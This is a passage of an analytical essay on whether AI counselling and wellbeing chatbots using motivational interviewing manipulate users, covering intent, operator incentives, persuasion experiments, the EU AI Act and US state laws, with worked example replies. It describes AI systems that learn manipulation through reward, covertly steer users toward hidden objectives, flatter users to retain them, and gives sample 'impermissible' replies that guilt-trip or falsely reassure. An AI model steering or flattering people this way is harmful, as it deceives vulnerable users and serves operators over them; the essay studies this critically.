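Neither Colby's argument nor Weizenbaum's settles whether an AI counsellor manipulates people. Colby asked only whether patients benefit, and people can benefit from manipulation, as the woman does when her friend tricks her into staying away from an abusive partner. Weizenbaum's objection applies to every program that replaces a therapist, including one that shows Joan both columns of her thought record and hides nothing. To show that an AI counsellor is manipulative, a critic would have to identify a more specific difference from a human therapist than its being a machine.

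### Compassion

Miller and Rollnick rely on the counsellor's compassion to keep MI from serving the counsellor's own ends. Software may have no compassion, in which case an AI counsellor has the techniques without the safeguard. Kong and Moon found that models would produce unethical sales talk in the style of MI.

But compassion wasn't enough for human counsellors either, as Black and Forsberg's well-meaning oncologist showed. Somebody still has to choose the right target, and a hospital or developer can do that before the conversation starts.

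Compassion also guides a counsellor during the conversation. Suppose Ruth's counsellor sees her wince as she sits down and realises that her knee is much worse than the referral suggested. A counsellor who cares about Ruth will stop recommending the exercise class, even without a rule that says to. Developers can write rules only for situations they foresee. A language model can respond sensibly to some situations they didn't foresee, but if Ruth mentions that she has trouble with stairs, the model may give more weight to its instruction to promote the class.

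Whether the model feels anything matters less here than whether it would stop pursuing the target change when the client's situation called for it. Developers can test that by giving simulated clients good reasons not to change. A clinic has no comparable test for a new counsellor's compassion and usually has to rely on references and an interview.

### Must a manipulator intend anything?

Several accounts of manipulation, including Noggle's (1996), require intention. Susser and colleagues describe the manipulator as influencing someone "intentionally and covertly". If software intends nothing, it can't manipulate anyone on these accounts, even if its conversation with Joan matches a manipulative human's word for word.

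Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, suggest a less demanding sense of intent, in which a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. A system can meet this definition whether or not it has a mind. The definition distinguishes a summary that is lopsided by chance from a consistent pattern of lopsided summaries that serve a goal. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) applies the same definition to techniques that a system uses "purposefully".

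Carroll and colleagues describe four conditions for intent that Henry Ashton borrowed from criminal law. The system must have had alternatives, be able to observe the result, foresee that its action would cause the result, and benefit from it. CAMI, the counsellor that searches for topics likely to motivate a client, comes close to meeting all four when the result is change talk. It drafts several replies, reads the client's response, estimates beforehand which topics will work, and has the goal of moving the client toward preparation.

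It makes some sense to say that CAMI intends to evoke change talk, as human MI counsellors do. On Noggle's account, though, CAMI would manipulate Joan only if it also aimed to make her overestimate how much she wants to change, and nothing in its design represents that overestimate as a mistake. Software like this can therefore intend to steer people without intending to trick them, though they may end up just as mistaken as if they had been tricked.

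Other definitions leave intention out. Carroll and colleagues discuss one by Zachary Kenton's team, in which manipulation depends on whether the influence bypassed the person's deliberation, left a faulty mental state or had repercussions, and on whether the person's response benefited the system. These criteria apply equally to humans and machines. Kenton's team admit that the definition might also cover a harmless story that plays on the reader's emotions.

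The intention could also lie with the people who built the system. A company that kept whichever version of its counsellor produced the most change talk, without caring why it worked, would meet Klenk's test of indifference. But Carroll and colleagues are mainly concerned with manipulation that no designer wanted. Training can create an *incentive* for manipulation, meaning that manipulating users raises the system's reward. For example, a video service that rewards its software for time watched may end up drawing users into a long series, because people who have already watched six episodes feel they should finish.

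A reward for change talk could likewise train a counsellor to elicit polite remarks rather than sincere ones, if polite ones are easier to get. This could happen without anyone at the company planning it. Carroll and colleagues hold designers responsible for safety even when their systems act unpredictably. Baron's view of recklessness supports them, since a company that knew the reward might have this effect and didn't check would be reckless about its method.

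### Sympathy from software

In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology, argues that chatbots can't put themselves in another person's place because they haven't lived a human life and have never been small or feared death. If an app tells Joan "I know how hard those evenings are," the claim seems false.

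Even if Joan knows she is talking to software, that doesn't fully answer the objection. Owen knew what the florist's poster was for and still felt guilty. Weizenbaum reported that people became attached to ELIZA, and warned that even brief use could "induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". His evidence was anecdotal, but even a milder effect would matter here, because a client who feels understood may be slower to ask what a summary left out.

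Colby answered that a program only has to "deliver the requisite simulated conversational goods". Other critics of Weizenbaum pointed out that aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. That comparison works for a passenger who just wants to reach a destination, but less well for Joan if part of what she wants is for somebody to understand her.

Most of what an MI counsellor says doesn't depend on the counsellor's feelings, though. Joan can correct the statement "You wake at three and wish you'd stopped at one glass" whoever makes it, because it is about her. A developer could keep such reflections and remove sentences about the speaker's own experience, such as "I know how hard that is." The program might seem colder, and some users would probably like it less, but the developer would no longer be asking them to trust it on the basis of experiences it hasn't had.

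Warm wording can also hide a failure to understand. In *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care*, Rahsepar Meadi, Sillekens and colleagues mention a test in which an adult posing as a child told a chatbot about being raped. The chatbot replied that this "shows me how much you care about connexion". Of the 101 articles they reviewed, 29 discussed empathy and humanness and 24 discussed deception and the tendency to treat software as human. Only 12 discussed autonomy, so scholars have paid more attention to whether the sympathy is fake than to where the chatbot steers the conversation.

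### What the operator is paid for

Health professionals can face commercial pressure too. Some vets' pay depends on what their clients spend, and private clinics need to fill beds. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025) is therefore too generous to professionals when it says that they try to reduce suffering while chatbots work to increase their companies' advertising revenue. But a counsellor who dislikes a clinic's target can quietly ignore it with a client it doesn't suit. The clinic has to persuade or replace its staff one at a time, whereas an operator can change a chatbot's instructions for every conversation in an afternoon.

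Which replies an operator has reason to favour depends on how it makes money. Suppose Joan says that she should drink less but wine is her only way to relax. A company that relies on subscriptions mostly needs her to keep coming back, so it has a reason to favour "Nothing else lets you relax the way wine does," because she will feel understood. An insurer that pays for results has a reason to favour "You think you should be drinking less." A supermarket might prefer its shopping assistant to give the first reply and then offer her a deal on wine.

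Commercial interest can produce too little steering as well as too much. Brünahl (2026), in *From Alliance to Nexus*, argues that chatbots flatter and agree with users partly because this retains users, whereas therapists have to challenge clients and then repair the strain this causes. He considers the risk highest with programs that console people and ask follow-up questions but never disagree. In such a relationship, apparent agreement about goals is only the program repeating the user's goals back to her.

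MI counsellors deliberately avoid confrontation too, so a program that doesn't argue with Joan isn't necessarily flattering her. But if she mentions that she snapped at her daughter and then changes the subject, an MI counsellor will probably come back to it, while a program that has learned to keep her comfortable may not.

An AI counsellor is easier to accuse of manipulation if its operator hides its own interest in the conversation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user toward an objective hidden from her. It cites Shen and colleagues, who found that AI agents with hidden incentives changed users' beliefs in everyday advice conversations, at least in the short term. Joan's human counsellor could be honest with her in fifteen seconds by stating the aim and the technique. An AI counsellor should also explain who pays for the conversation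 and what they are paying for.

### Persuasive power

Language models can now persuade people by text better than human experts can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral. Conversations in the first experiment lasted a median of 14 minutes.

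The human persuaders had help and incentives to do well. The debaters included four world champions, who helped choose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win £1,000. Many returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

| Persuader | Shift in agreement beyond the control group (points) |
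|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | about 13.9 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers slowed it down, it made only about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Participants could barely tell when claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to whether they thought their partner had made things up (*r* = 0.05).

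In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with the control group, and canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity raised it by about 7 pence.

An MI counsellor who gave Joan 37 facts about alcohol would be doing MI badly. The method depends on Joan making the case for change herself, whereas these experiments tested arguments that come from someone else and that participants can recognise as arguments. The experiments are more relevant to a general assistant that answers Joan's passing remark about her drinking with six well-informed paragraphs. They also can't show that an AI is especially good at selective reflection.

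In 71 percent of their conversations, the human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and reflective listening than on facts, which is closer to counselling. These conversations were no more persuasive than the others. But the persuaders chose and reported their own style, and changing a stranger's view on policy isn't much like helping an ambivalent person with a decision she faces every evening.

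Two other findings give more cause for concern about counselling. Even at human speed, the AI matched coached champions, so an AI counsellor that wrote short replies could still be as persuasive as an expert. And in the donation experiment, participants rated the AI well above the canvassers for helping them plan when and how to act and for building from small commitments to larger ones, which is closer to what counsellors do. (They rated it higher on everything, so some of this may just reflect having been convinced.)

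The effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. This is reassuring about a single conversation, but Joan might talk to an app every night, and these experiments didn't test the effects of repeated conversations.

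### One direction for everyone

A counsellor with enough clients can have a large effect without being unusually persuasive. Suppose a million people in Ruth's position use the same app, and 5 percent are so evenly divided that a lopsided summary would settle their choice. If the app's summaries favour the exercise class, they would tip all 50,000 of those people toward it. If the same people saw human counsellors, half of whom favoured the class and half staying at home, 25,000 would go each way.

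In much of MI, human counsellors already steer clients in the same direction. Hardly any encourage drinkers to drink more, so replacing them with software wouldn't make clients' choices much more uniform. Uniformity is a greater worry for choices on which sensible counsellors would differ, such as whether to leave a husband, retrain as a nurse or have a second child. People who ask several friends about these choices can compare advice with different biases, but the comparison is less useful if the friends have all asked the same assistant.

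### When users stop checking

An e-coach suggests actions to help people keep to their own standards, such as going to bed on time. In *Autonomy-Respectful E-Coaching Systems*, Kamphorst (2020) argues that users may become complacent and stop assessing the suggestions against their own goals, plans and values. They would then have less of a say in the course of their own lives. This could happen even if the operator is honest and the advice is good.

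In March, when her app proposes a walk on Thursday, Joan considers whether she wants one. By June she goes without considering it. She hasn't acquired a false belief, and nobody has pressed her. But the main protection against a lopsided summary is a client who adds what it left out, such as "And I'd hardly see Alan," and a client who has stopped checking won't do that. Asking whether she would endorse the app's influence on reflection doesn't help much either if she no longer reflects on it.

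People also defer to doctors and personal trainers, often sensibly. Joan can let the app choose between a walk and a bath without giving up anything important, because she has decided what the choice is for. It would be more serious if she let the app decide how much she should drink, or whether drinking should still be her main concern. Human counselling usually ends, and the client then has to manage alone, while an app can go on making suggestions for years.

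Kamphorst recommends designing e-coaches to counter complacency. One simple way would be for Joan's app to ask her every few weeks what she wants to work on, before showing her last answer. If she can't say, the app should stop making suggestions until she can. Joan would then use the app less, so the operator's willingness to include this pause would also show how much it cared about her answer.

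### Advantages of software

A researcher can give a program Joan's two sentences a thousand times and count how often it reflects each one. She can then change the target behaviour, or make Joan older or poorer, and count again. Nobody could do this with a human counsellor, who would soon notice the repetition. Human practitioners are also poor judges of their own MI, so a clinic that relies on its counsellors' own reports may know less about how they steer clients than a developer could learn about its software in a day.

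This advantage depends on access to the system. Carroll and colleagues note that outsiders can rarely monitor a company's recommender system without its permission, and that companies seldom give it when the results might embarrass them. Joan can't run a thousand conversations either. An operator may also replace the model after the test, so someone has to keep testing.

Software doesn't get tired or burn out, an advantage noted in some of the articles that Rahsepar Meadi and colleagues reviewed. In MI, consistency may be most useful when the aim is neutrality. Human counsellors find it hard to give two options equal attention, but a program can keep a tally of Ruth's six reasons and include them all in the summary. But a language model's wording will vary, so developers should check that its replies are balanced across many conversations, including late in long ones.

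The advantage most relevant to manipulation is that people can leave easily. Refusing a doctor can be awkward, but Joan can close an app mid-sentence without explaining herself. *A Critical Discussion of Strategies and Ramifications of Implementing Conversational Agents* (Herbener, Klincewicz and colleagues, 2025) argues that software could help people who fear stigma because it can't judge them socially. In one review it cites, stigma ranked fourth among ten barriers to seeking care. Fear of judgement also leads patients in treatment to hide things from practitioners.

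If Joan isn't trying to look good, her change talk is less likely to be politeness, so the app is more likely to reflect back something she means. She may also say sooner how much she drinks. Turkle objects that intimacy without vulnerability isn't intimacy and doesn't prepare people for human relationships. That matters more if Joan uses the app in place of friends than if she wants help getting through Tuesday evening without a bottle of wine. But she could be wrong to feel that her conversations are private, because the operator may keep a record of what she types. Leaving could also stop being easy if she becomes attached to the app.

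For many people, the alternative is no counsellor. Herbener and colleagues cite estimates that only 33 percent of people with depression in high-income countries, and 8 percent in low-income countries, receive care from authorised professionals. In another reply to Tekin and Delehanty, Haneen Abu Ghanem and Dov Greenbaum say that regulators should compare AI counsellors with what people can get, which may be a waiting list. Hidden steering is still dishonest when the alternative is a waiting list, but banning a useful program would also harm people, which is a reason to try fixing the steering before banning the program.

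### Chatbots that support autonomy

In *Autonomy-supporting chatbots*, Basar, Balaji and colleagues (2026) aim for "volitional" behaviour change. The word suggests they mean autonomy as felt volition. Erkan Basar, who studied chatbots for smoking and sexual health for his doctorate, recommends against using general chatbots to change health behaviour. His reasons, given in Radboud University's *How a chatbot can give (ethical) advice on how to quit smoking*, are practical. He says these chatbots produce the most probable next word rather than what is best for the person, and that their makers design them to keep people engaged. He thinks this can lead to manipulation or harm.

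Basar's alternative is a chatbot for a single topic. Health professionals plan the conversation in advance, following MI, so that the chatbot asks smokers about their own motives and responds in ways that respect their autonomy. A language model adds enough variety to keep people talking over weeks or months, which the older scripted programs couldn't do. Basar wants such chatbots to supplement human counsellors, for example when a smoker craves a cigarette at midnight.

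This deals well with some of the differences between software and people. Experts who know why they chose each question can supply some of the concern for the client that a program may lack. A narrow topic also largely settles the direction, because someone who opens an app for quitting smoking has usually chosen that goal, whereas Joan hasn't chosen one when she asks a general assistant what to do with leftover wine.

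But structure doesn't make the influence fair by itself. Experts can write a one-sided summary as easily as a model can, and a smoker may feel entirely free while the program ignores half of what he says. An MI style doesn't guarantee more motivation to quit either, as He, Basar and colleagues (2024) found in their trial with smokers.

His criticism of general assistants may also be too broad. Developers now train them to do more than continue a text plausibly, and general-purpose models produced recognisable MI when given detailed prompts in MIBot and the Bengaluru study. A more durable advantage of an expert-written structure is that the experts can publish it. Joan's doctor could then read which of her remarks the program will pick up, and ask why it never returns to the one about relaxing.

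## What therapy chatbots and wellbeing assistants may do

The European Union bans AI systems that manipulate people into serious harm. Several American states instead restrict who may offer therapy and what a chatbot may claim to be. None of these laws was written with selective reflection in mind, and applying them to it gives some odd results.

### The European ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* break its ban on manipulation into four conditions, all of which must hold:

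1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort a person's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair her ability to make an informed decision, so that she decides something she otherwise wouldn't have.
4. Her decision causes significant harm to her or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

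The guidelines don't bind anyone, as Radel-Cormann (2025) notes in *Prohibited AI practices*, so a court could read the ban differently.

Selective reflection might meet the condition about techniques. The Commission's examples of subliminal techniques include "misdirection", or drawing attention to some content so that people don't notice other content. A program that keeps returning to Joan's health and never to her evenings comes close to this, although she can read every word it writes. Nobody needs to have planned this, because the Commission, citing Carroll and colleagues, says the ban also covers systems that learn manipulative techniques from their training data or from the way developers reward them.

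The condition about distortion is harder to meet. The guidelines require that the person's ability to decide be substantially reduced and that she decide differently as a result. Ruth's lopsided summary changed her decision only because she was evenly divided, and few people would call that a substantial loss of ability. The ban is therefore poorly suited to small distortions, even if they determine what thousands of people choose.

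Most MI would escape the ban anyway because it does no significant harm. The Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to quit smoking. It places the chatbot outside the ban because any discomfort is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it, and because the chatbot makes no hidden attempt to influence decisions "beyond promoting healthy habits". That is quite a large exception, since on most accounts of manipulation a hidden influence isn't acceptable just because it is good for people.

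The Commission takes a stricter view of a wellbeing chatbot that encourages users to exercise without rest or water. If the provider could reasonably expect some users to follow this advice and have a heart attack, and took no precautions, the ban applies whatever the provider intended. The ban might also apply to a chatbot that talked Ruth into the exercise class if the class badly damaged her knee. It wouldn't apply if she was only sore on Wednesdays, because the guidelines exclude minor injuries and temporary discomfort.

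Consumer law is probably a greater legal risk for the chatbot that uses MI to sell mattresses. The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices doesn't require significant harm, and the guidelines mention a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a consumer's decision. An estate agent who described a flat the way Dev did would be a good example.

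### Can a wellbeing app claim the medical exception?

*Recital 29*, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, says the ban shouldn't affect lawful medical treatment. This includes psychological treatment of a mental disease, if it follows the law and medical standards, "for example explicit consent". The guidelines say such treatment may even use subliminal techniques if the patient explicitly agrees.

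A wellbeing app would have difficulty using this exception. Companies often tell customers that such apps are not medical treatment, and they can hardly then tell a regulator the opposite. Joan's consent wouldn't solve the problem, because the recital gives consent as one example of a medical standard, not as a substitute for the rest. The claim would be weak if she downloaded the app from an app store to "build healthier habits", but much stronger if a clinic prescribed the same software as part of her treatment for alcohol dependence and supervised its use.

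Losing the exception matters only if the company's app would otherwise meet all four conditions, including the one about harm. The company can also rely on the guidelines' distinction between manipulation and lawful persuasion. The Commission says persuasion gives people relevant and accurate information, explains the system's objectives and how it works, and leaves them able to make up their own minds. In its example, an app may use subliminal techniques to teach a language if it does so openly and users freely agree.

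By that standard, a wellbeing app should give Joan something like her human counsellor's fifteen-second explanation, covering the aim and the technique. Telling her only that she is talking to an AI would not be enough.

The EU has since amended the Act, but not in a way that affects counselling. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, describes two new bans that apply from 2 December 2026, one on systems that generate intimate images without consent and one on systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

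### Illinois and the states that followed

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, bars anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. Licensed professionals may use AI for scheduling and record-keeping, but they may not let it engage in "therapeutic communication" with clients.

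The Act's definition of that phrase includes talking with clients to understand or reflect "their thoughts, emotions, or experiences", which aptly describes what an MI counsellor does. The Act also bars therapists from letting AI "detect emotions or mental states". This rules out a program like CAMI, which begins every reply by estimating how ready the client is to change.

The Act exempts self-help materials that are available to the public and don't purport to offer therapy. A blank thought record on a screen would almost certainly qualify. A program that reads what Joan has written and suggests a reframe is less certain to qualify, because the Act's broad definition of therapy includes services that "improve" someone's mental or behavioural health.

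This law doesn't protect Joan from manipulation as such. It bans companies from offering her a chatbot therapist, even one that gives fair summaries, but allows a licensed counsellor in Chicago to give her a lopsided one. The law's defenders could reply that Joan can't tell a fair chatbot from an unfair one, and that a counsellor could lose their licence. That is a reasonable argument for requiring some oversight, but a weaker one for requiring a human to do all the talking.

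Other states have copied parts of the Illinois law or taken different approaches. The table draws on the National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* and Moen's *State Laws on AI Therapy and Mental-Health Chatbots* (2026), a survey published by an app company.

| State | Main rule for chatbots offered to the public |
|---|---|
| Illinois, Maine, Rhode Island, Vermont | A qualified professional must provide the therapy |
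| Nevada | No AI may claim to be a therapist, and nobody may offer one programmed to provide mental health care |
| Colorado | No AI may claim to be a therapist, and from 2027 health plans may not pay for AI psychotherapy |
| Tennessee | Nobody may advertise an AI as a qualified mental health professional |
| Utah | Mental-health chatbots are legal but must disclose that they are AI |

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) counts every state in the table except Utah as having a ban. That is too simple, because a company can apparently keep offering the same chatbot in Tennessee if it changes the advertising. Honest labelling helps, since people expect a therapist to put their interests first and may not expect that of an app. But a chatbot that truthfully tells Joan it isn't a therapist can still ignore half of what she says.

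Utah's law may do more to reduce the motive for manipulation. According to Moen, it bars companies from selling what users type or using it to target advertisements. A company that can't profit from Joan's remark about wine has less reason to encourage her to say more about it.

California would have joined the stricter states under a bill to stop companies from offering psychotherapy through chatbots, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026. He called it too broad and invited a narrower version, and its author plans to try again in the session that begins in December. Moen reports that no federal statute covers AI therapy. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, selected participants in July 2026 for a pilot of digital health devices, and the National Law Review describes the federal programme as including an AI device for certain Medicare treatments.

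### New York's rules for children

New York has gone furthest in regulating what chatbots write. Its governor signed a law on 28 October 2026 that applies to conversations with under-18s from 1 January 2027. El Cronista's *NY bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids* reports that companies must also apply it to anyone they haven't confirmed is an adult, and that penalties can reach $25,000 per violation.

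Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026) lists the features the law prohibits, several of which concern methods that counsellors use every day. A chatbot may not flatter a minor, make emotional appeals, or ask about the minor's emotions beyond what it needs to answer the prompt. It may not draw on anything the minor said about their health or personal life more than twelve hours earlier, or in a previous session.

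These rules would stop a program from bringing up last week's argument at home whenever a teenager hesitates about a goal, but also from remembering the teenager's reasons *against* the goal, which it would need for a fair summary a week later. In the Associated Press's *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026), policy analyst Justine Gluck says several of the law's categories are broad or undefined, and asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins." An open question such as "How did that feel?" is close to that line.

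Courts may settle some of these questions before lawmakers do. The Associated Press also reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, claiming that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults in breach of consumer protection laws.

In most places, the law leaves developers much freedom in how their programs steer adults. In the three cases below, "permissible" means that a reply does reasonably well on the test questions about manipulation, whether or not state law allows it.

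### A therapy chatbot: Joan wants to drink less

Joan installs a therapy app and tells it she wants to get down to two glasses of wine on weeknights. The app explains that it will ask more about her reasons for cutting down than about her reasons for carrying on, and she agrees. On Wednesday she writes that she should drink less, but that wine is her only way to relax.

A therapy chatbot may say, "You want to get down to two glasses, and wine has been your way to relax. You said you hardly drank on your walking holiday. What were those evenings like?"

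The app steers Joan in this reply by asking about evidence against her belief and not about the two miserable evenings she spent without wine. But she chose the goal, she knows how the app works, and it mentions what she likes about wine. If the holiday was a bad comparison because she was exhausted by eight every night, she would know that and could say so.

**Impermissible:** "It sounds as though part of you is ready to stop for good. How would your daughter feel if you did?"

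Joan asked for help cutting down to two glasses, but this reply substitutes the app's own goal, presents it as something she said, and uses her guilt about her daughter to get her to accept it. The reply could also be dangerous, because some heavy drinkers have seizures if they stop suddenly. A rater might still score it well, since it is a complex reflection followed by an open question that invites change talk. If the developers think Joan should consider stopping altogether, the app can ask whether she would like to talk about that, and tell her to see a doctor before she stops.

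An app can also fail Joan by steering too little. It might reply, "You've had a hard week, and nothing relaxes you like wine, so go easy on yourself." She would probably like this reply, and it would score well on any survey of whether she felt understood. But she came for help doing something she finds difficult, and the app has talked her out of it.

Such agreeableness does more harm the greater the danger. Suppose Joan writes that she has had four drinks and is about to drive to collect her daughter. The app should tell her not to drive and to call a taxi. This is not manipulative, because she can see exactly what the app is telling her to do and why. Developers who worry about manipulation sometimes do better to make a program disagree openly than to make it disagree less.

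### A coaching tool: Denise's employer is paying

Denise's company gives its staff a coaching app. She tells it that her manager passes her over because of her race, and describes the three promotions she didn't get.

A wellbeing assistant may say, "Three white colleagues got promoted ahead of you, two with less experience, and the explanation changed each time. Discrimination is a real possibility. Who else was eligible? Your employer pays for this app, so it would be better to get advice about your rights from someone independent, like a lawyer or a union representative. There may be a time limit for making a claim."

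**Impermissible:** "He probably hasn't noticed how much you do. What could you do this month to be more visible?"

The second reply is the comforting reframe again, and it is worse here because the employer benefits if she believes it. The company may never have asked for such replies. It might only have renewed its contract with whichever vendor reported the largest fall in staff stress, and the comforting reframe would help produce that fall.

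This is one of the few cases in which the European ban might apply to a reframe. If the app's reassurance leads Denise to miss the deadline for a claim, she could lose a lot of money, and the Commission counts financial loss as harm. A regulator would still have to show that the app used a manipulative or deceptive technique, not just that it gave bad advice. The guidelines allow some leeway for false statements a model makes incidentally, but less if the provider intended the system for a sensitive area such as health.

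An insurer's interest can be closer to the user's own. If Ruth's insurer pays a coaching company for every customer who joins an exercise class, the insurer may save money because she stays well. But the coaching company gets its fee when she signs up, even if she never goes. Its app should tell her about the fee before it mentions the class. A flat fee for each customer, whether or not they join a class, would be better still, although the insurer would then find it harder to know what it was getting for its money.

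Users of a tool like this also need to know who can read what they write. Denise can't speak freely about her manager if she suspects that the company can see the conversation, and her consent means little if she expects her manager to hold a refusal against her. Colorado has dealt with one version of the problem, the payer's influence, by stopping health plans from paying for AI psychotherapy. This also leaves people without the therapy if they can't afford to pay for it themselves.

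### A general assistant: a cocktail for Saturday

Joan tells a general assistant that she has plenty of red wine in the house because she has been drinking most of a bottle a night. She asks for a good cocktail to make for friends on Saturday.

The assistant may give her a recipe for a New York sour (whiskey, lemon juice and sugar with red wine floated on top) and then add, "You mentioned drinking most of a bottle a night. If you'd ever like to cut down, I can help with that, and a doctor can tell you how to do it safely."

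**Impermissible:** "Happy to help! First, what is it about the evenings that makes you reach for a glass?"

Joan might find the question useful, and a counsellor could ask it in good conscience. But she asked for a recipe and has not agreed to discuss her drinking, let alone to have the assistant steer her toward drinking less. Making her answer before she gets the recipe also puts mild pressure on her, because it makes refusing harder.

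A subtler mistake would be to halve the whiskey without telling her. That might do her some good, and it would almost certainly be lawful under the European guidelines. But it would still be a trick, because she would serve her friends a weak drink believing she had followed the standard recipe. The assistant could openly offer a weaker or alcohol-free version and let her choose.

Reasonable people could disagree about the sentence on cutting down. Customers wouldn't welcome it from a barman who said it to everyone, and Joan may feel that the assistant is holding a passing remark against her. But she volunteered a fact that would worry most friends. Saying something once, after answering her question, seems about right. If she ignores it or says no, the assistant shouldn't bring it up again when she later asks for something unrelated, such as a recipe.

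### Agreeing the goal

In both bad replies to Joan, the program pursued a goal she hadn't set. A developer can prevent much of this by having the program ask what she wants, record that goal in her words and let her change it. The program should ask separately whether she wants help deciding what to do or help doing something she has decided on.

An experiment suggests that this could make people less keen. In *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (Schimpf, Christoforakos and colleagues, 2026), 543 people in the UK each set a goal of their own, such as running a marathon or learning Python, with one of five chatbots. The control chatbot explained what makes a good goal and a good plan, then only recorded what people wrote. The second provided *guidance*, using fixed questions to lead people through the process. The third added *suggestions* to this guidance, giving three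 examples tailored to the person. The fourth instead added *feedback* to the guidance, asking about whatever was missing. The fifth had all three features.

Raters used a scale from 0 to 4 to score how specific the goals were and how well the plans linked an action to a time and place. Participants rated their own intention to act.

| Chatbot | Specific goal | Quality of plan | Intention to act |
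|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 2.15 | 0.85 | 5.87 |
| Guidance | 2.74 | 2.11 | 5.56 |
| Guidance and suggestions | 2.63 | 1.79 | 5.52 |
| Guidance and feedback | 3.41 | 3.29 | 5.36 |
| All three | 3.62 | 3.24 | 5.22 |

Guidance helped, and feedback helped a good deal more. Adding suggestions to guidance made no detectable improvement. But people who used the chatbot with all three features were less inclined to act on their plans than people who used the control, and the difference was statistically significant.

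Schimpf and colleagues offer several explanations. One is that people who work out exactly when they will train for a marathon may notice how much of their week it will take. If so, the chatbot helped them, and some were better off finding out in ten minutes than in three months. Another is that a chatbot that keeps asking for more detail may make the goal feel less like their own. If so, it damaged the sense of acting by choice that psychologists think people need to keep going. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, and nobody checked whether the participants later reached their goals. It also used GPT-4o in December 2024, so a newer model might handle the conversation better.

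A company that picks the version of its app with the highest motivation scores may pick a worse one. In this study, it would have picked the control, which produced the worst plans. Schimpf and colleagues recommend helping people find a suitable goal before making it specific, which their chatbots didn't do.

They also found that the chatbot with all three features felt more like a person, and that people who felt this more strongly were more committed to their goals. They suggest that designers could use this to hold people accountable. I would be wary of doing that with Joan, because software can't be disappointed in her and so she has no reason to drink less for its sake.

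The feedback chatbot's instructions contain a simpler approach, which is to ask about one missing element at a time, offer no examples, and add nothing new when summarising the user's goal. A program that followed the last instruction could not have told Joan that she was ready to stop for good.

### Stating the technique

Illinois has a strict definition of consent that designers elsewhere could use. Consent must be a specific written agreement that the person can withdraw, and accepting general terms of use that mention AI among other things doesn't count. In Illinois, this definition applies when therapists use AI on recorded or transcribed sessions. A wellbeing app could apply it to steering by showing Joan a short explanation on a separate screen and letting her choose between help with cutting down and a neutral conversation.

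Some people will close the app when it explains its technique, and others will tap "agree" without reading. The explanation may also weaken the technique. The app can help people who skip or forget the explanation by answering honestly whenever they ask why it said something. Explaining once at the start and again when the goal changes is probably enough, since an explanation every few minutes would be tiresome.

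### Reflecting both sides, or staying neutral

Giving both sides equal time isn't always right. Joan has asked for help with drinking less, and a full decisional balance could weaken her resolve. The app can instead keep a list of everything she has said for and against cutting down, and let her open it whenever she likes. It can then keep asking mostly about her reasons for cutting down without hiding the rest. However, some users will find a reason to drink when they read the list.

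The app should switch to neutral counselling if Joan says she no longer knows what she wants. It should also start out neutral when a decision is hard to reverse, such as leaving a husband or donating a kidney, or when the operator profits from one of the answers. Neutrality will leave undecided some people who would have been glad of a push. The app will also sometimes mistake a bad evening for a change of mind. Asking "Do you still want to get down to two glasses, or are you rethinking that?" takes one message and is better than having the model guess.

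### Showing the evidence for a reframe

When an app suggests a reframe, it can show which of the user's own statements support it. Callum would see his nine passes and four problem sheets beside "I can pass this if I do the work." Denise would see nothing beside "He probably hasn't noticed how much you do," because she said nothing that supports it. If the app had to cite a supporting statement, it might first ask her about other possible explanations. But the model could also make up a plausible statement, so developers would have to check that users really said what it cites.

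Users will feel relief more slowly, as Denise did with the accurate reframe. A company that adopts this design may look worse than its competitors on the chart it shows investors or the employers who buy its product, and some distressed users will leave for an app that cheers them up faster.

### Letting the user stop

Joan should be able to drop the goal, end the conversation or delete what she has written without the app telling her that it will miss her or that she is letting her daughter down. The operator loses subscriptions as a result. Some users are also worse off, because they quit on a bad night and would have been grateful in the morning if something had stopped them.

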